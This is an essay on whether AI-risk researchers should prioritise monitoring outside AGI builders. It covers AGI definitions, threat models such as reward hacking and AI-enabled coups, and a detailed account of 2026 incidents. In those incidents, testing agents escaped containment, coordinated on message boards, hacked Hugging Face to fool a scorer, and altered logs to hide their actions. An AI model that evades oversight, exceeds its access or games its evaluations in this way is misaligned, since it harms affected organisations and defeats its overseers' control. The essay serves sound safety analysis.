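# Monitoring other builders of human-level general intelligence: the risks they pose and the case for making it a priority

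## What the question asks and how it arose

Monitoring other builders of human-level general intelligence means regularly tracking the companies, states, laboratories and individuals trying to build an artificial system about as capable as a person. The people with most reason to do this are a fairly small community of researchers, writers and funders who think such a system could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. Few of them control a project likely to build one. They can also study how to make such systems safe, argue for laws or try to persuade the builders, all of which takes people and money. The question is whether monitoring should take priority over this other work and, if so, how a small group can do it well.

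The question took shape around 2013 at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that year. The institute hoped to build a safe human-level general intelligence, more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), before anyone else built an unsafe one. Fox and Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), wrote that others would probably build AGI first. By September 2026 OpenAI, a company with vastly more money than the institute ever had, was welcoming customers to "the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

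### Human-level general intelligence

A human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that does about as well as a capable person across most kinds of intellectual work, including kinds for which nobody prepared it. A system can have breadth without skill, or skill without breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI therefore arrived with language models, a view that drops the requirement of skill. OpenAI's 2018 charter asks for more than parity with humans, defining AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Caporal quotes in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human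 AI in their filings* (2026). Superintelligence is a still higher standard, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

"About as well as a capable person" can also be read in two ways. The EA Forum's reference entry *Artificial intelligence* distinguishes a strong sense, in which the system matches people in each of the capacities that make up human intelligence, from a weak sense, in which it matches them in the aggregate. A machine that is brilliant at mathematics but has almost no memory might qualify in the weak sense but not the strong one.

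Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), compared AI systems with a well-educated adult. They adapted the tests that psychologists use on people and averaged the results over ten domains into a score from 0% to 100%. They found that the systems of the time were narrower than such an adult overall but far smarter on some specific tasks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging, because a strong domain can make up for a severe weakness elsewhere. This disagreement affects how close an unfinished system is judged to be, which is what somebody watching a builder wants to know. It doesn't affect what counts as 100%, since an average can be perfect only if every part of it is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses that the adult standard requires parity in every domain, so the uneven systems of 2025 fail it. "Most kinds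 of intellectual work" is a looser standard that allows a few weak spots but not many.

Some researchers think the comparison with humans is unworkable. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ enormously in education, culture and access to tools, so "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, and that human skill is itself adapted to a narrow range of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees that human cognition is not really general. These are good reasons not to base a formal proof on the term, but they matter less when deciding which developers to monitor. *The Relativity of AGI* calls "human-level" a sociological comparison, which is roughly what monitoring requires, because those doing it worry about what a system could do in human society.

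#### The hard case: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is close to human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, ran it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in another. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to keep. The other preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions.

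The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) explains that Astra's 62.7% is the fair comparison with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Many people had used the 99.9% instead, but the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still huge. Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and in the more generous harness Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

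ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, while its games are small closed worlds with fixed rules. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also expects a real AGI to solve the games inside the standard harness, where Astra fell well short. The computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly told Information Age that the games test fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but leave out much else that belongs to AGI (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, 2026).

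Others were less cautious. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. It also finds that many of the tests researchers have proposed have never been run on Astra.

It is reasonable to conclude that Astra has not been shown to equal a capable person across most intellectual work, but the case is close enough that informed people can disagree. The games are good evidence that it can handle work nobody prepared it for. The evidence of breadth is patchier. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% on its own knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model.

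Whether Astra is AGI matters less for monitoring than the public argument suggests. A project belongs on the watch list because of what it is trying to build, whether or not it has succeeded, so watching OpenAI was right either way. If Astra is AGI, the watchers have less time than they hoped. The harness matters more for monitoring, because developers can call the features behind the 99.9% score through OpenAI's ordinary interface. A watcher who judges only the bare model will therefore underrate what people can do with it.

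### Outside builders

An outside builder is any company, state, laboratory or person that is trying to build a human-level system and is not answerable to the community monitoring it. Most frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable at the time, are outside builders. A company is still an outside builder if it employs dozens of people who share the community's fears but cannot stop the company.

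A state programme clearly qualifies as a builder. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes a "US National Project" in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide. The team asks how such a project could bring in existing efforts at home and abroad. This would complicate counting builders. If a government absorbed four companies, monitors would have one builder to track instead of four, and probably far less published information about it. A government might also run a secret project, one whose existence the public does not know of.

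When a company has an unreleased model, the company is the builder and the model is part of what it has built. This distinction matters when judging how far a builder has got. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and independent mathematicians had yet to confirm it. Anthropic has also reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude improved a mathematical bound related to the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Outlook India recounts in *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026). Such work is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Because of internal deployment, a company's best public product is only a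 lower bound on its progress, though this does not make OpenAI or Anthropic a secret project, since it is public knowledge that they exist and what they do.

It is harder to say who counts as an outside builder when a model has open weights, meaning that its maker has published the trained numbers that make it up so that anyone can run or alter it. Most people who alter these models want something modest, such as a better assistant for an online shop, but a few might be trying to build a human-level system. Those few matter even if they lack compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems (measured in operations, chips or electric power), because a builder can get a long way without retraining anything. The Next Web reports that a harness from Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. This is only suggestive, since Nvidia is a large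 company and Claude Opus 5 does not have open weights. The MIRI team has a related worry that as capable models spread, more people can do frontier development and a coordinated pause becomes harder. Aim again seems the right test, so an outside builder is someone who sets out to turn published weights into a general system, not someone improving a shop's assistant. Since nobody can follow everyone who downloads a file, watchers will mostly have to follow whoever publishes the weights.

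Brain emulation means copying the structure of a brain in enough detail to run it as software. A team that tries this with a human brain counts as an outside builder, because a working copy would be artificial and about as capable as the original. People around the Institute were discussing the idea. One commenter on Fox and Sotala's essay expected emulations to arrive before any other kind of AGI, and *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a list of strategic questions from the same community, included whether to "push" on the technology. An emulation team would publish in neuroscience and spend its money on scanning brains, so a watcher who reads only about language models would miss it. A hospital laboratory that maps brains but doesn't intend to run them does not count as a builder.

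### Monitoring and its neighbours

Monitoring means regularly collecting and assessing information about what outside builders are doing, how far they have got and how dangerous their designs are. People often confuse it with several other activities. Suppose a new company leases a large data centre, hires forty researchers and announces that it will have a human-level system by 2029.

Someone monitoring the company keeps a file of its papers, job advertisements and electricity contracts, along with what departing staff say in public. Every month or so, they check what has changed and whether the design looks likely to produce a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

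A forecaster would ask how likely the company is to succeed by 2029, or more often how likely anyone is. In 2012–13, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of AI experts about human-level AI. The median date for a 10% chance was 2022, according to a summary by the research group AI Impacts. Such forecasts help in judging how urgent the problem is, but they can't be used to identify which projects to worry about.

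ARC Prize could measure Astra because it had access to the model. A tester couldn't begin evaluating the imagined company's work until there was a model to run and permission to run it. Even then, the results would describe one finished system and leave out whatever the company was training next.

Verification means checking, usually with agreed access, that a builder is keeping a rule or promise. If the company had promised to limit its compute, inspectors might read the meters at its data centre. There may be plenty to monitor even when there is no rule or promise to verify.

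Spying would mean breaking into the company's systems or planting someone on its staff to learn its plans. States can do this, and one of the MIRI team's scenarios relies on it. In that scenario, countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, which works only if security is tight enough to keep out terrorists but loose enough for rival governments to see in. A private community that tried the same would be breaking the law, and any builders who had been listening to it would probably stop. It can use only what builders publish, what outsiders can lawfully observe and what insiders may lawfully share.

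### What "strategic priority" means

Making monitoring a strategic priority means giving it scarce people and money before safety research, policy work or public outreach. Calling for this goes much further than saying that monitoring is useful, which hardly anyone would deny.

The Institute's own choices show that making one activity a priority means doing less of others. It used to do research, run rationality training and put on a conference, the Singularity Summit. By April 2013 it counted only the research as its own work, as MIRI (2013) told its supporters. A separate organisation had taken over the training, and Singularity University had acquired the Summit. MIRI had also spent dozens of hours between January and March planning what to do next, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. It decided to put less effort into public outreach and to turn its research towards the mathematics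 of "Friendly AI", its name for systems whose goals stay good for people, rather than towards monitoring other projects.

The same trade-off had come up before on a smaller scale. According to a comment in one of the Institute's planning documents, hosted by Open Philanthropy (2011), two people who had been working on an "AGI literature review" were now preparing demonstrations for a conference. The group was small enough that two people were a sizeable share of its capacity for reading other people's work. Anyone who argues that monitoring should come first ought to be able to say what other work should stop to make room for it.

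### What changed between 2013 and 2026

Ben Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, people who talked about building real thinking machines got a reputation as nutcases. Goertzel and a few others took up AGI anyway. Their projects were still small in 2013, including OpenCog, which Fox and Sotala used as their example. Someone at the Institute conceded in reply that it would probably not have a lead over other builders, and that the people then working on AGI were probably not the ones who would build it first. That guess has held up well. Sotala later co-wrote *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the proposals for dealing with the danger, published in a physics journal.

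By 2025 the MIRI team had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies explicitly aiming to build systems that exceed humans at most cognitive tasks. Musser credits the idea of AGI with steering trillions of dollars of investment. Caporal counts 29 companies that have referred to AGI or superintelligence in filings with the American securities regulator since January 2023, 21 of which first did so after June 2025. In late November 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. A few days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Some of this is salesmanship, but there is little doubt that these companies are trying to build such systems.

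The main builders have therefore become easy to find, but it has become harder to see how their systems work. In 2013 OpenCog was one of the few AGI designs that outsiders could look at, and it was far from clear that it would ever matter. In 2026 Astra clearly matters, but ARC Prize, which tested it more closely than most, could not see the reasoning the model carried from one request to the next.

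Governments now also follow the leading developers and support a regular International AI Safety Report, while investors, journalists and testing organisations examine every release. Another person reading OpenAI's announcements therefore adds very little, but might add a lot by looking for a builder that nobody else follows.

MIRI's own position has also changed. In 2013 it meant to build a system itself, so other projects were its rivals, and it might have joined a race in which builders give up caution for speed because they fear another will finish first. It turned towards policy and communications in 2023, and its governance team now wants the world to be able to halt frontier development. MIRI once used information about other builders to see how far behind it was, but the main use of that information now would be to help persuade someone else, usually a government or the builder itself,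 to act.

Much of the original problem remains. The builders are not accountable to the people who worry about them, and learning that a project is dangerous does not give anyone the power to stop it. The famous companies may not be the only ones that matter. The community also still has too few people. The MIRI team's agenda lists about 400 research questions, including some about how to measure a lead or find out what a rival's project is doing, and the team expects to make progress on only a small subset.

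## How a human-level system built by others could cause harm

A human-level system could cause harm by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, or by obeying a malicious person. Anyone judging an outside builder has to consider both dangers, because making a system more obedient reduces the first but can increase the second.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises the theory behind the fear of unintended goals. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A brilliant system that somehow acquired the goal of computing digits of pi would use its intelligence to compute them and would not come to see the goal as silly. Very different goals also call for similar means. Gaining resources and improving itself will usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that is. The system will fail to achieve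 it if somebody switches it off or gives it another goal, so it has a reason to prevent either.

This theory shows only that dangerous goals are possible. How likely they are depends on how a system gets its goals, which differs a lot between designs.

### Hand-built mixtures of methods

OpenCog's developers combine programs that reason logically, learn from examples and direct attention, and that share one store of knowledge. They also write the system's goals by hand. Fox and Sotala noted that OpenCog has a variety of human-like drives rather than a single overriding goal from which its other goals follow.

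Such a system could go wrong because its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. Its hand-written goals may also be fragile. One commenter on the essay doubted that a mixture of methods would reliably represent even a simple goal such as winning at chess. After a small change of setting, it might solve a mathematically similar problem instead without detecting the difference. A system with such unstable goals is less likely to pursue one of them ruthlessly, which weakens some of the usual arguments that AGI would seek power. But the same commenter pointed out that if builders try many different mixtures, at least one is more likely to seek resources. The overall risk therefore depends on the number of such projects as well as the danger of each.

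An outsider can learn more about this kind of design than about most others, at least when the code is public, as OpenCog's is, because the system's drives can be read in the code. It would be worrying if the system could rewrite those drives or did more and more of its thinking with code it had written itself. Another commenter argued that human-like learning requires a system to write such code, and that checking each piece separately is not enough because the pieces interact.

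### Agents made from trained neural networks

An agent made from a neural network acquires any goals it has through training, and nobody writes them down. The developer first trains the network to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge and a tendency to imitate people. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. To turn the network into an agent, the developer gives it tools, such as a web browser, and lets it take many steps without asking for approval. Any goals the agent has are stored in the network's billions of numbers, which nobody can read directly.

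The main danger is that a network can learn to earn a high score in a way its trainers did not intend, without doing the job properly. Developers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack (2026) describes an early episode from 8 May. OpenAI had given an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete, but had unintentionally made the task impossible by blocking the internet access the agent needed to reach the source files. After working at it for a long time, the agent tried to break through one of the few services it could reach. It failed, but within days other agents were leaving each other notes asking for missing files.

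OpenAI found that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The research model that led the July attack on Hugging Face was trained while agents could communicate by leaving notes. It probably learned to leave notes during that training, though the timing alone does not prove it.

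Everitt and colleagues report a suggestion by the engineer Eric Drexler that might avoid some of this. AI research could become superhumanly capable through a collection of specialised tools, none of which makes long-term plans. Bostrom and the writer Gwern feared that builders would be too tempted to turn tools into agents, and the developers of language models have since done so.

An outsider can see which tools a company gives its public agents, how long it lets them run unsupervised and whether users catch them cheating. These signs can come late. OpenAI's agents were passing notes in May, and the company described this publicly in August.

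### Brain-like learning systems

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, expects the most dangerous systems to learn roughly as the brain does. *Foom & Doom*, his pair of essays from 2025, starts from the view that most of the human brain, including the cortex, learns nearly everything from scratch. A smaller part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger, pain and the social instincts that make people care about each other. A brain-like AGI would copy the learning part and get its drives from a reward function, which is code that scores how well things are going from moment to moment.

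Byrnes fears that researchers will work out how the learning part operates before anyone knows how to write the social instincts as code. The resulting system could be as clever as a person but care about nobody. He thinks language models are safer in this respect, because they get most of their abilities by imitating human writing and pick up human habits from it. Punishing bad behaviour might not help, because a system that loses reward whenever its makers catch it lying might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest.

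Nobody has built a human-level system like this, so Byrnes argues from neuroscience and much simpler learning programs. His conclusion also depends on a fairly clean division between learning and drives, which may not hold. If he is right, though, outsiders would have little evidence of what was coming. He expects that once somebody finds the right learning algorithm, a small team could get from an unimpressive demonstration to a superhuman system with little further research and modest compute, so tracking data centres would not reveal that team. A watcher could look for papers on how the cortex learns and for companies hiring computational neuroscientists, then ask what they plan to use as a reward function. It would be a bad sign if a team close to a working system had never considered this.

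### Whole brain emulations

An emulation would get its goals from the person whose brain the team copied, so the team would not have to define human values in code. This is reassuring if that person is decent.

An emulated person might change over time. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's argument that an AGI could think up to a million times faster than a human. At that speed, an emulation would live through about 2,700 years in a day, and nobody knows what that would do to a human mind. Commenters on Fox and Sotala's essay disagreed about how bad gradual change would be. One compared it to people no longer valuing honour as the ancient Greeks did, which does not feel like a catastrophe. Another answered that how the change happens is irrelevant if the future lacks the things people now care about.

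A builder might instead edit the emulation to keep it loyal. A commenter called this mind enslavement and doubted that anyone would volunteer for it. Even if customers paid extra for loyal emulations, everyone else would have to rely on the customers' good intentions. The commenter also expected that builders would have to judge the edits by testing the emulation's behaviour.

Outsiders would probably get some warning, because a team would likely emulate animals before people, and outsiders could compare an emulated animal's behaviour with the living animal's. Once the team moved on to people, they would want to know whose brain it was copying, how fast the copies would run and whether anyone was editing them.

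### Whether small errors add up

Fox and Sotala argued that a rough safety measure, such as one offering only "a 40% promise of safety", could be better than a perfect one that nobody was likely to finish in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied that people who think this approach carries a 60% chance of disaster really face a chance close to 100%.

His reason was that an AGI might modify itself a billion times. Suppose that each modification has a chance *q* of corrupting its goals, independently of the others. The chance that *n* modifications all leave the goals intact is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one corruption is

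1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is one in a billion and *n* is a billion, this comes to about 63%. If *q* is one in a hundred million, it is 99.995%. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion modifications, *q* would have to be about one in a hundred billion, and ordinary testing could not confirm a figure that small. Yudkowsky concluded that a designer has to avoid an independent chance of failure at each step. He thought this might be feasible because a computer chip is highly deterministic, so a program could in principle check each change by something closer to proof.

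The arithmetic is right, but other commenters disputed its assumptions. One argued that the errors could not be independent, because the design either contains a flaw that corrupts modifications or does not. If there is a 30% chance that it does, the risk from that flaw is at most 30%, however many modifications follow. Clean modifications can also lower the estimate, though only for flaws that show up often. Ten of them reduce the 30% to about 0.04% if the suspected flaw would corrupt half of all modifications, but leave it almost unchanged if the flaw would corrupt one in a million. The same commenter noted that the total risk could stay small even over an endless series if the system made its modifications more and more secure as it grew more capable.

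Another commenter objected that a mistake need not persist for a billion modifications, because the fourth or tenth version of the system might find and fix it. The reply was that a flaw in how a system judges its own modifications could make it mislabel errors and introduce more of them. Somebody also pointed out that a system can learn what its makers intended as a fact, like the mass of the Moon, without changing what it is trying to achieve.

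The objection about independence seems to me the stronger of the two. It removes the near-certainty, but every version could still inherit a single flaw. A system could plausibly repair mistakes that make it worse at its task, since it has a reason to fix them. It is much less likely to repair mistakes in its goals, because a system with the wrong goals has a reason to keep them. People would have to make those repairs, so anyone monitoring a builder should ask whether it checks each new version before using that version to help make the next.

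### Harm by intent

People can misuse a system even if its design has no flaws. In November 2026 Google's threat intelligence team warned that attackers were using AI systems to scan software updates, work out which flaw each update fixed and build an attack on it. Enikos' *Google* (2026) reports that the systems do this on their own, though a human operator still takes part in the wider attack. John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, said that the attacks differed in speed and scale and did not depend on pioneering methods.

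A company can block dangerous requests to a model it runs on its own computers, but not to copies that others run once it has published the weights. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Frank Teruel of the security firm Arkose Labs pointed out that open-weight models are only a few months behind, and that copies people have already downloaded will never have such safeguards. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a vice-president at OpenAI, expects malicious actors to deploy swarms of agents deliberately and to equip them better than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

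It is less clear how much crime would follow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that most cybercriminals use surprisingly simple technology and are held back by the difficulty of turning break-ins into money. Better tools for breaking in would not remove that obstacle, though it matters less to spies and saboteurs, who may not need to make money.

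A seizure of power is the extreme case of misuse. Someone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems able to do these people's jobs could remove the need for their cooperation. They worry that such systems could be loyal to one leader or have hidden loyalties, and that a small group could have exclusive access to the best ones.

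One person could use a human-level system to seize power by running a great many copies that all obey them, while everyone else lacks anything comparable. A single copy that matched one capable person would not be enough, and a builder with close rivals might never have such an advantage. Monitors who checked only whether a system follows instructions would rate a usurper's system very highly. It is at least as important to find out who can give the instructions, and whether anyone inside the organisation could stop them.

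### The incidents of 2026

#### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit flaws in software. A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and intended the test environment to keep them off the public internet.

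One warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI took the service offline after finding that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

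From 8 July, agents again reached the internet and set up a new message board. Forlini reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages there, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. They shared discoveries and divided up the work. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[BIG], often coordinated efforts to hide what the others had done, including changes to the records of their own actions. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. By the end, agents had run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

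IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. The investigators found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, and inferred that the agents were looking for the answers. METR and Redwood Research, independent research groups that read the agents' recorded reasoning, concluded instead that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This second explanation is more convincing because Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own systems.

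Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data had been affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, it found that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the following day.

#### Other incidents

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, citing incidents involving RubyGems (a public software repository), the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but had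 made only 27 public. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. If the numbers are right, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have known about roughly a third of the cases.

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

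The reports about Meta and Google are thinner. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* says that a Meta employee got a reminder from Muse, the company's AI agent, to reply to a private Signal message, and so learned that Muse had read it. Meta called such cases isolated and blamed hallucinations for several of the agent's other worrying actions. The same article mentions an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit with Google's Gemini agents. If a person directed that attempt, it was misuse and has little to do with losing control of a system.

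#### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test. In pursuing that ordinary goal, they acquired access they were not supposed to have and hid what they were doing, much as the theory about shared means predicts. This should count as some evidence for the theory, even though the goal came from the test and presumably ended with it. The incidents do not show that any of these systems had a lasting ambition to gain power.

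The incidents also do not show how the companies' public products would behave. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, which is plausible but is the company's own assessment. The number of incidents does not show how often agents misbehave, because the number also depends on how many times the companies ran them. Trouble at three companies may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three involved a single outside firm, so a weakness in that firm's methods might account for part of the pattern.

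Some observers think the alarm was mostly hype. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that they simply followed a logical path to an outside server. Weak restrictions do explain how the agents got out, but not why they then altered the records of what they had done.

All of these systems were agents made from trained neural networks, so the incidents provide almost no evidence about brain emulations or the brain-like systems that Byrnes fears.

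### The case for ordinary engineering and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people can contain such systems with the kinds of measures that have worked for other technologies. They think extra effort will probably do more good in control, which means restricting an AI system from outside, than in alignment, which means changing the system so that it is less inclined to do harm. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do and propose standards for how AI companies run themselves. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is bound to be catastrophic, and would rather strengthen defences against particular dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

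The attack on Hugging Face supports much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that known methods of control would have prevented it, and OpenAI's timeline makes this plausible, since its staff had found the agents' message board two weeks earlier. The agents were also bad at covering their tracks, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's "continuity hypothesis" that dangerous behaviour becomes obvious while systems are still far from able to cause serious harm, giving society time to react. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* cites the Morris worm as an encouraging precedent. A graduate student released the program in 1988, meaning only to gauge the size of the network, but a bug caused it to disable about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. The shock helped institutions prepare for deliberate attacks.

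But the measures existed and OpenAI did not use them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they also paid too little attention to what can go wrong during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. These are large concessions, because the case for relying on institutions depends on those institutions doing their job. California alleges that OpenAI still had not fully learned the lesson by 20 September, after it had tightened its security. An agent escaped again during training, and OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

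*ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a more basic objection. It says the view that AI is a mere tool, controllable without technical breakthroughs, is "deeply wrong". It also criticises the inference that if AI's effects arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies. The incidents cannot settle this because they involved agents that people could still catch and stop, while the objection concerns systems that might be too capable for that. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that control will keep up only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

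The law could supply some of the pressure. DT Next's *Product liability* argues that lawsuits forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes and tobacco to change how they did business. It suggests holding AI companies to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it did not know of the danger beforehand. California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The injunction the state also wants could matter more.

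All of this works best against a company with a known address and money to lose. Nobody can sue an anonymous group that has altered published weights. If a government built its own system, its own courts and regulators would have to restrain it.

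## The argument for making monitoring a priority

Courts and regulators can restrain some builders and not others, and a private community might hope to fill part of the gap by watching. The argument for putting this ahead of the community's other work has five premises:

1. Someone outside the community will probably build a human-level system first.
2. Builders differ in how dangerous they are, and one bad outcome is enough.
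3. Outsiders can tell which builders are dangerous in time for it to matter.
4. Someone can act on a warning.
5. Monitoring does more good than the same people would do through safety research.

The first four would show that monitoring is useful. Making it a priority also requires the fifth, which is much the hardest to defend.

### Someone else will probably build it first

In 2013, Fox and Sotala argued for monitoring mainly because they expected other teams to move faster. The Singularity Institute wanted to complete a theory of safe AI and then build a machine that followed it, while other teams could use any rule of thumb that worked. Fox and Sotala thought this freedom would give those teams a decisive lead. Finishing the theory wouldn't close the gap, because turning it into a working machine would also take compromises and rules of thumb. Fox and Sotala compared the theory to AIXI,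 a mathematical ideal of intelligence that researchers had managed to scale down only into toy systems.

People at the Institute had told Fox the opposite, that a team doing safety research might come out ahead because the research forces it to settle basic design questions every AGI builder eventually faces. One defender of this view expected that understanding the problem would get results faster than trying things that looked like they might work. The reply was that clever rivals would also try to understand the problem, and would fill the gaps in their understanding with whatever worked.

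Yudkowsky disputed the remedy, not the claim about speed. Fox and Sotala gave their 40% safe method a 40% chance of being ready, against 10% for the perfect method, so it offered a 16% chance of a good outcome instead of 10%. Besides arguing that errors add up, Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working, and that he knew perfectly well they had none. On Fox and Sotala's figures, the rough method has to be at least 25% safe to match the perfect one, so the two sides disagreed about whether it was that safe, and neither had a way to measure it. Fox and Sotala conceded that if the first AGI was certain to improve itself explosively soon after its creation, the perfect method would be the right bet however slim its chances, but they didn't think anyone could be that certain.

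None of this makes the Institute more likely to finish first. If Yudkowsky was right, the faster teams were using methods that nobody could make safe, which is a reason to worry more about them.

A better objection is that careless systems may not work. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from October 2013, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI's being safe might be correlated with its working at all, because many dangerous designs would understand the world so poorly that they failed before they could threaten anyone. Yudkowsky answered that although a safe system has to work, a system can work without being safe. Failed predictions can correct a system's false beliefs, but not its goals. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, guessed in the same conversation that the easiest and fastest route to AGI would be a "massive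 kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, which is close to what the agents of 2026 are.

The premise now looks close to certain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also hold that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes probably never had much chance of success. Still, Amodei's career shows that other builders can be careful, so it matters what would happen if a fairly careful one built AGI first.

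### One bad outcome is enough

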